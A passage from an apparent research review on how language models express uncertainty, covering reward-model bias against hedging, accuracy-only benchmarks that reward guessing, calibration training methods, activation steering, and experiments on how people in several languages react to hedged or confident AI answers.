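The reward model trained on these preferences showed a much larger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies that used 30 common phrasings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with boosters 0.82, and replies with hedges −1.86. Developers usually train reward models so that a score difference d means a probability of σ(d) that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies would mean that people prefer the plain reply 99.7% of the time, far more often than the raters did. The short test replies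 may have been unlike anything in the training data, so the exact scores may be unreliable. But all five reward models in the newer tests described earlier also gave lower scores to replies with hedges.

Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more hedged examples to preference data and teaching raters about their bias against hedging. Swapping the labels on existing pairs would take less work, but they warn that it could introduce new biases.

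### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the tests used to compare models also encourage guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. A model that has a chance c of being right scores c points on average by guessing, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever c is above zero.

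Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |
| Always guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68% | 36 |

The model that guesses ranks first on accuracy, despite its 32 errors. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a false claim.

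The argument holds even if developers don't train on the benchmarks, because they use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how relying on scores in this way could affect a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA without and with the safeguard.

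| Model | Accuracy | Errors cost 1, model not told | Errors cost 1, model told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks should penalize errors and state the penalty in each question. The middle column shows that the penalty alone makes the safeguard worthwhile, even if the model isn't told about it. Stating the penalty matters because no single level of caution suits every use, so a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to have the level of caution that suits it.

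One reply to this argument is that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, concedes this and says only that evaluations encourage guessing. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) is consistent with this weaker claim. Among 15 models, the most accurate was not the best calibrated, several did worse than random guessing with calibrated confidence would, and newer models were not always better calibrated. We would expect this pattern if developers selected for accuracy alone, but it could have other causes.

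Another reply is that real users rarely say how much an error would harm them, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt includes a penalty for errors and go on guessing everywhere else. Changing the tests would also do little unless developers then changed how they train models, because the models in the RiskEval experiments barely reacted to stated penalties.

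The argument is also better at explaining why models don't abstain than why they don't hedge. "Probably Paris" earns the same point as "Paris" if the grader ignores the hedge, so accuracy scores give a model no reason to drop "probably". The pressure against hedges must come from elsewhere, such as human ratings or graders that mark hedges down. Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to adapt tests to hedged answers, but their proposal covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

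### Adding calibration to the reward

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with the same kind of score, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this reward. Their model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and receives

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

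p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, stating 50% or 90% gives 0.45, and stating 100% gives 0.40.

A model that states its confidence honestly earns p² on average, where p is the chance that its answer is right, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not ensure this. With only the Brier term, an honest 70% answer would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0. Other scoring rules that reward honesty can replace the Brier score if their penalties have an upper limit. The logarithmic score has no such limit. If the best answer to a hard question had a 50% chance of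 being right, stating that confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Compared with training on correctness alone, the new reward lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%, but it reduced the calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. A second model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well, but a developer would have to run both models.

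The main drawback is longer output, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. This raised the average response from 92 tokens to 249. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement comes from the reward.

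### Training a model to state what its activations show

Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate new answers throughout training. Xi and colleagues instead used ordinary fine-tuning on answers whose stated confidence they had edited. They trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answer would be right, using the model's activations just before it answered. The model then answered each training question 20 times, and the researchers replaced its stated confidence with the probe's estimate. Another model filtered out responses whose wording contradicted the new number. Finally, they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited responses, producing a model that doesn't need the probe when it runs.

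Fine-tuning reduced the calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 and raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.928 on new questions from TriviaQA, the source of the training questions. The same fine-tuning with unedited numbers reduced the error only to 0.159, so most of the reduction came from editing the numbers.

An alternative label is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. These labels were closer than the probe's to the model's true accuracy on each question, but training on them gave a calibration error of 0.227 on other question sets, compared with 0.113 for the probe's labels. To find out why, Xi and colleagues mixed the two. Labels that kept the probe's ranking of the responses but took their values from the measured accuracy gave an error of 0.145. Labels that kept the accuracy ranking but took the probe's values gave 0.233, so the ranking mattered most. They think a model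 can learn to report what its activations contain, but has to memorize variation in accuracy that the activations don't reflect. The trained models fitted the probe's ranking more closely, which supports this explanation.

The choice of label also matters in mathematics. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five kinds of label and reports high (poor) Brier scores for those based on token probabilities, agreement among samples, or another model's judgement. Xi and colleagues' probe avoids this problem partly because they fitted it to whether answers were correct.

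The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Among several answers to the same question, it ranked right ones above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.65. It also misses firm misconceptions. When the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67. The method requires access to the model's activations during training, so people who can use the model only through a commercial interface can't apply it.

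### Rewarding what a reader concludes

Both methods above train a numerical confidence, but most answers contain only words. Two projects from 2024 rewarded models for how their text affected a reader. In linguistic calibration, developed by Neil Band and colleagues, a simulated reader uses a passage to forecast the answers to related questions, and the model that wrote the passage gets a higher reward if the forecasts are good. In LACIE, by Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, a simulated listener decides whether to accept each answer. Training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects.

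The Brier score can illustrate how such a reward encourages hedging. Suppose an assistant has a 70% chance of being right when it says a museum is open on Mondays. A reader takes "It's probably open" to mean 70% and "It's open" to mean 95%. The expected reward is −0.21 for the hedged sentence and −0.27 for the unhedged one. The model doesn't need a list of what each phrase means, because the reader's forecasts provide that information.

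A listener that only accepts or rejects answers gives a coarser training signal. The model can get the maximum reward by expressing just two levels of confidence, one for answers it predicts are right and one for the rest. This teaches it wording that separates right answers from wrong ones, but not wording that distinguishes a 60% chance of being right from an 80% chance.

The weakness of both approaches is that the simulated reader may interpret words differently from people. If it interprets "likely" as 90% and people interpret it as 70%, the model learns to use "likely" for claims that have a 90% chance of being correct, and people will trust those claims too little.

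### Fitting the words to a confidence score

Another way is to measure the model's confidence first and then choose words that match it. In 2025 Bryan Eikema and colleagues added hedges to models' answers to reflect how consistently the model gave each one, then fine-tuned the models on the hedged answers. MetaFaith, also from 2025, aims to match wording to confidence through prompts alone, using ideas from research on how people monitor their own thinking. Fine-tuning on consistency doesn't require a list of correct answers, but it only matches the wording to how consistent the answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will learn to state it without hedging.

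Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answers:

1. The model answers a question 20 times. Sampling consistency is one possible measure of its confidence.
2. A formula fitted on questions with known answers corrects this confidence c to c′ = σ(w × logit c + b).
3. The software looks up the five closest phrases in a list of hedges, each with a record of how confident it sounds and how much readers differ about it.
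4. A second model rewrites one of the answers with the help of these phrases.

For example, if w is 1 and b is −1, the formula turns 90% into 77%, and the second model might add "probably" to an answer that had no hedge.

When agreement among samples was used to measure confidence, rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three question sets. It worked better than telling the model to hedge and kept more of the original content. When the second model was given the target confidence without the list of phrases, it kept the content equally well, but its wording matched the target less closely.

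Three small language models stood in for human readers of these rewritten answers, and the same three had scored the phrases in the list. Yeh and colleagues checked the models' scores against human ratings, but the evaluation still favours phrases that these models interpret consistently. The paper also uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean how little a reader would be surprised to learn whether the answer is right. The method needs a lot of computation, since each answer takes 20 samples and a rewrite.

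### Steering the wording

Ji and colleagues use the direction they found for uncertain wording to correct a model while it runs. When a detector flags an answer as probably wrong, they add the direction to the model's activations. The amount they add is the model's semantic entropy minus how unsure its answer already sounds, with both on a common scale and negative values set to zero. They therefore add the most when a model gives varied answers in a confident tone.

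The table gives percentages of questions, averaged over three question sets. Before steering, almost every wrong answer sounded confident, so the first figure in the second column is also the total share of wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong and confident | All wrong answers, after | Right | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
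| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident errors fell in every model with little loss of right answers, but much of the improvement came from refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, of which 6.7 came from fewer wrong answers and 3.4 from expressing doubt about the wrong answers that remained. In Qwen2.5 7B, they fell by 13.5 points, of which 8.5 came from added doubt.

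The choice of direction matters more for some sets of questions than for others. As a control, Ji and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B in random directions. On TriviaQA, this reduced confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as much as the uncertainty direction did (19.0%). On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, random directions reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, but the uncertainty direction reduced them much further, to 26.2%.

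Measuring semantic entropy requires sampling many answers to each question. Predicting it from the model's activations before the answer starts takes less compute. Ji and colleagues call the results comparable, but on TriviaQA the prediction method barely reduced confident errors, to 22.3%.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

A method is much more useful if it also works on questions unlike those used to train or fit it. The table compares methods that change the stated number. For the Brier reward, "before" is the base model without further training. ConfTuner applies a Brier-type loss only to the final number, and "question average" is a variant of self-distillation that gives every answer to a question the same label.

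| Method | Trained or fitted on | Tested on | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Brier reward | Mathematics | Five other sets | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Rescaling the stated number | TriviaQA | Three factual sets | 0.542 → 0.274 | 0.715 → 0.714 |
| ConfTuner | TriviaQA | Three factual sets | 0.542 → 0.125 | 0.715 → 0.815 |
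| Self-distillation, question average | TriviaQA | Three factual sets | 0.542 → 0.099 | 0.715 → 0.785 |
| Self-distillation, question average | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.127 → 0.057 | 0.697 → 0.848 |

Rescaling halves the calibration error but doesn't make wrong answers easier to identify. The Brier reward, ConfTuner and self-distillation improve both calibration and discrimination. Training on correctness alone made both slightly worse on the six sets, with a calibration error of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.50. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding accuracy can make confidence less reliable on other tasks. On HotpotQA itself, however, the same training reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 as accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%.

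The rows can't show whether the Brier reward or self-distillation works better, because the models and tests differ. Xi and colleagues trained on one set of short factual questions and tested on similar sets. On competition mathematics, their original probe still ranked answers usefully, but its percentages were no longer calibrated. Damani and colleagues trained their model on HotpotQA and tested it on mathematics and graduate-level science, a bigger change than switching between similar sets of factual questions. Its remaining error of 0.21 is large, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

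Training that improves calibration can also reduce accuracy. When Damani and colleagues gave the mathematics model example analyses before reinforcement learning, its calibration error on the five other sets fell further, to 0.18, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

Among the methods that change words, rewriting improved calibration on every combination of question sets. A correction fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, reduced calibration error on MMLU by 62%, while one fitted on MMLU itself reduced it by 50%. Yeh and colleagues explain that the errors on MMLU were less one-sided, so fitting on it produced a weaker correction. This also suggests that corrections transfer because a strong general reduction in confidence helps on every question set if the model is overconfident on all of them. Like the rescaling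 in the table, the formula does not normally improve discrimination.

Steering also transfers well across datasets. The direction from TriviaQA reduced Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors on NQ-Open exactly as much as NQ-Open's own direction. The direction only changes how certain an answer sounds, so the method uses the semantic entropy measured on each question to determine how unsure the answer should sound. Adding the direction at a fixed strength would make both right and wrong answers sound less certain. Prompts that ask for hedges risk a similar effect, although they made Claude Sonnet 4's wording considerably more informative in the tests described earlier.

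Damani et al. and Xi et al. evaluated the numbers their models stated, so their results don't show whether the trained models would also hedge more sensibly when nobody asks for a number. Researchers could test this directly by asking the trained and original models ordinary questions and comparing how well their unprompted wording separates right answers from wrong ones.

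## How readers interpret and act on uncertainty phrasing

Suppose an assistant has learned to write "The museum is probably open on Mondays" only when it is about 70% sure. The word "probably" helps the user only if it changes what she does, for example if she calls the museum before buying a train ticket. Readers also have to respond selectively, because hedges that made them distrust everything would reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) but increase under-reliance (rejecting right ones).

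In all the experiments below, participants read answers that the researchers had written, edited or recorded in advance, and couldn't ask the system a follow-up question.

### Answers without a marker

Models often answer without a hedge or booster, so it matters how people read a plain statement. In the 2024 study that also counted models' hedges, Zhou and colleagues tested this with trivia questions about hard-to-remember capital cities. Participants saw the start of an answer from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They never saw which city Marvin named, so they could judge the answer only by its wording.

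The 25 participants each saw 106 questions. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that opened with a booster, such as "I'm certain it's", and on about the same share of those that opened with a plain phrase, such as "The answer is". They relied on about 10% of the answers that opened with a hedge.

One possible reason is that people expect machines to be sure. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then estimated the agent's confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as either another person or a robot. Participants thought the robot was more confident, even though the researchers had generated both agents'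 accuracy and response times in the same way.

The same thing happened when the researchers called the agent a computer algorithm, and when the task was a general knowledge quiz. The difference was smaller when the agent categorized emotions, a more subjective task. In the last experiment, the researchers manipulated participants' beliefs about the agents' ability and found that these beliefs contribute to the illusion.

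These agents only picked options, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs. If it does, readers will tend to overestimate a chatbot's confidence whenever it doesn't express any.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Readers can be too confident in an answer even when the model's own confidence is accurate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in an answer, taken from its token probabilities, with readers' estimates of the chance that the same answer was right, based only on the model's explanation. In the paper's illustration, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, but a reader of the explanation puts it at 0.95.

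The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the reader's confidence in its answers match the model's actual accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is 90% confident in ten answers, of which nine are right, and 50% confident in another ten, of which five are right. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart gives all 20 answers 90%. That is too high, since only 14 are right, and it doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

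| | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 0 | 0.74 |
| Human confidence | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The study had 301 participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, the explanations came in nine versions, which combined three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths.

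Participants who read the default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the explanation's opening words matched the model's confidence, so that the explanation began with an expression of doubt when confidence was low.

The choice of questions probably made these effects larger than they would be in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would overestimate how many of these answers were correct. Matching the wording to the model's confidence also helps more when that confidence varies a lot than when it is nearly always high.

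### Hedges placed at random

A reader who believes an answer less may still act on it. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues measured what people did by asking 404 participants eight yes/no medical questions that most of them couldn't answer from memory. Participants could use any source, including internet searches. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, edited them slightly, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

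One group saw only answers that began with "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half the answers began instead with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

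| | No AI system | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the system | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct final answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |

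First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 percentage points compared with no hedges. They also significantly lowered agreement, confidence in the system's answers and willingness to use it. Impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any of these measures.

Random hedges can improve accuracy because they prompt people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Checking was worthwhile in this experiment because the system was wrong half the time. Even with first-person hedges, participants did no better than those who had no AI system.

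An exploratory analysis separates the questions the system got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the percentage of participants' final answers that were correct.

| Group and type of answer | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| No hedges | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2 | 52.0 |
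| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1 | 48.0 |

An impersonal hedge lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by 15.2 when the system was wrong. If these effects held for a better system, random impersonal hedges would do more harm than good once it was right more than about 57% of the time. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 when it was wrong, which puts their break-even point at about 74%. These rough figures suggest that the benefit of random hedges depends heavily on the system being unreliable.

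Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. This holds when each hedged group is compared with the group that saw no hedges, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups. Individual impersonal hedges also had a larger effect than first-person ones, reducing agreement with the hedged answer from 84.7% to 70.9%. The drop for first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

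The first-person group may have done well because its members became warier of the whole system. Even on answers without a hedge, they caught more errors than the group that saw no hedges at all (43.6% against 33.0%). Participants' explanations of the hedges fit this account. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed them to limitations of the AI system itself, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, whose members more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

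### Hedges that match accuracy

Hedges should help more when they appear on answers that are likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three more groups of 25 people, who each played 50 rounds with Marvin. This time participants saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each round whether their decision had been good. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

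In the calibrated group, Marvin used boosters only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones. Participants understood this almost at once. In the early rounds, they relied on 94% of the answers with boosters and 7% of those with hedges. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and about 1%.

In the other two groups, five of Marvin's first 20 answers had misleading wording, and his wording in the remaining 30 rounds was calibrated. The table gives the average percentage of good decisions.

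| Misleading wording | Rounds with misleading answers | Later calibrated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters on wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedges on right answers | 66% | 98% |

People recovered from unnecessary hedges but not fully from false certainty. Participants who had seen boosters on wrong answers began to rely slightly more on hedged answers, even though all of Marvin's hedged answers in that group were wrong, so false certainty may also make hedges less useful.

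These results show that people can learn to use hedges under very favourable conditions. Marvin's wording was perfectly or almost perfectly informative, and participants got feedback after every round, whereas a chatbot user may never find out that an answer was wrong. The researchers also removed the 20% of participants with the lowest scores to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably raised the averages.

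Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave no such feedback. Their 184 participants first solved each of 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system and could change their answer. The advice came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers had scripted both the advice and the confidence statements, and ten of the 20 suggestions were right.

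The confidence was calibrated for eight puzzles (high for right advice and low for wrong advice), reversed for seven, and moderate for five. Advice with calibrated confidence raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for advice with miscalibrated confidence.

The study measures two kinds of mistake. The automation bias score covers participants who first answered correctly but then received wrong advice. The conservatism bias score covers those who first answered incorrectly but then received correct advice. A score above 1 means participants made the wrong choice more often than the right one.

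| Bias score | Calibrated confidence | Miscalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias (following wrong advice) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias (rejecting right advice) | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Most participants whose first answer was right kept it, even when the system gave wrong advice with high confidence. The bigger problem was that participants usually rejected right advice when the system gave it with low confidence.

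Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the system's confidence was miscalibrated. A simpler explanation is that participants followed highly confident advice more often than other advice. When correct advice was miscalibrated, its stated confidence was always low, so this habit alone would make people reject it. The automation bias scores support this explanation because they are the same whether one groups the puzzles by calibration or by confidence level.

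The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without a confidence statement, so it can't show whether calibrated confidence is better than none. Each puzzle always had the same advice and stated confidence, so differences between the puzzles may account for some of the effect.

### When the system chooses its own hedges

A real system has to place hedges using an imperfect measure of its confidence, because it can't check its answers against the correct ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared such hedges with perfectly placed ones. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person, the Helper, sees a target pattern and tells an AI Worker (GPT-4.1) which pieces to place. The Worker sees 24 similar-looking pieces, so an instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" may fit more than one.

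The 210 participants read each recorded exchange from the Helper's point of view. They estimated how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the intended piece and how confident it sounded. They also said what they would do next, which could be to accept the move, undo it, ask the Worker to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions of the game:

| Version | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
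|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Description of the piece added | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, and hedges only on errors | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, and the system's own hedges | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, board visible | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Describing the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, and adding perfectly targeted hedges cut it by another 21. Participants who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. A precise description can help as much as a hedge because it gives the reader something to check.

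In the version with perfect targeting, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the Worker's errors. Participants accepted 34% of these hedged errors, compared with 59% with a description alone. They also accepted fewer of the unhedged errors (37% instead of 51%), but still accepted most of the correct moves.

To produce the system's own hedges, the researchers asked the model to state a probability for each piece and added a hedge when the entropy of these probabilities exceeded a threshold. This method hedged 42 moves, of which 29 were wrong and 13 right, a precision of 69%. The table compares how often participants accepted these moves, and the errors the method missed, with how often they did so when they saw only the description.

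| Type of move | Description only | System's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |

Hedges reduced acceptance of right moves more than acceptance of wrong ones. A person who judged all 42 hedged moves would accept about 4.6 fewer wrong moves (29 × 0.16) because of the hedges, but also about 4.9 fewer right ones (13 × 0.38). When 69% of hedged moves are wrong, as here, the hedges are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong move is worse than failing to accept a right one.

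In a live game, doubting a right move would usually do less harm than missing a wrong one. A doubtful Helper can ask "Which pink piece?" and lose a few seconds, while an unnoticed wrong piece spoils the pattern. The experiment couldn't measure this difference because participants' choices did not affect the recorded game.

The hedges' precision of 69% was only slightly better than chance, because about 64% of the Worker's moves in the study were wrong. GPT-4.1's stated confidence in its chosen pieces did not separate right moves from wrong ones in this part of the game (AUROC 0.5), although it did somewhat better over the full set of recordings (0.65). The study therefore shows the effect of hedges that are almost uninformative. A system with a better measure of its confidence could come closer to the result for perfect targeting.

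Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good, but the direct evidence for harm is weak. The system's own hedges were not significantly worse than a description alone, and the drop from 87% to 49% comes from only 13 moves and was not tested separately for significance. The evidence that the system's hedges were worse than perfectly targeted ones is much stronger, because the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong moves was significantly smaller, by 27 points.

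They also cite Kim and colleagues as finding that hedges lower acceptance without improving accuracy. That holds when comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group, where accuracy hardly differed. But the group that saw first-person hedges was significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw none. The two studies are compatible if hedges can improve decisions in two ways, by showing people which answers to check or by making them check more answers in general. The second works only when checking takes little effort and the system is often wrong.

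### Reported trust and behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a system would have missed most of these effects. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges changed how often participants agreed with the system, but not whether they believed it was trustworthy. The hedges did make participants less willing to use it, so even two questions about trust gave different results.

People's reports of their own behaviour can also be wrong. Participants in the same study said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

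Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared trust with error detection. Each of the 800 participants read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and edited others to omit a step, contain a contradiction or include an invented detail. They also varied the tone, using hedges ("might", "perhaps"), boosters ("definitely", "it is evident that") or more neutral wording.

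| Tone | Said the reasoning contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Participants reported fewer errors when the explanation sounded confident, but this was the only significant effect of tone, and their agreement and trust hardly changed. Hedging made little difference compared with neutral wording, so developers might gain more from removing confident wording than from adding hedges.

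The percentages in the first column combine correct detections with false alarms. Participants found 39% of the omissions, 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, an average of about 58%, but the percentages for the three tones average only 46%. They must therefore include the intact explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm. This means a confident tone might make people less willing to report any error, real or not. Park and colleagues also find that the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that the confident tone did make people miss some real errors.

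Trust depended much more on whether participants noticed a problem. Among those who read a flawed explanation, trust averaged 1.99 if they reported an error and 3.12 if they didn't, which is close to the 3.23 for intact explanations. A high trust rating may therefore only mean that the reader missed the error.

Ratings of usefulness have a similar weakness. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the usefulness of highly confident advice at 2.48 on average on a four-point scale, and low-confidence advice at 1.87. Whether the confidence was calibrated made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). Developers who chose wording by user ratings alone would favour confident wording even where it led to worse decisions.

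### Hedges in other languages

Most of this evidence comes from English, but how much doubt a hedge conveys depends on how often speakers of a language hedge. Japanese speakers, for example, commonly say the equivalent of "I think" or "maybe" even when they have little doubt. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, examined both what models write and how people respond.

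Researchers had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt contained ten example answers, half expressing certainty and half uncertainty. The models broadly followed the habits of each language. Hedges made up 59% of the certainty and uncertainty markers in GPT-4o's Japanese answers. Strong boosters made up 42% of its markers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

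In the second part, 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese answered trivia questions in both English and their other language. As in the first experiment with Marvin, they saw only the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models wrote too few hedges in Mandarin.

Participants relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones whenever the answer contained a marker, including a hedge, so the same people treated a Japanese hedge as a weaker warning than an English one. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones.

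To estimate the danger for users, Rathi and colleagues multiply the error rate of answers with boosters by how often people rely on such answers. For GPT-4o, this gives:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with boosters that are wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Reliance on boosters | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Over-reliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

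By this measure, the risk in Japanese is nearly 1.6 times the risk in English. But it applies only to answers with boosters, which are much rarer in Japanese. The risk across all answers would be

Risk = Σₘ P(m) × P(wrong | m) × P(rely | m)

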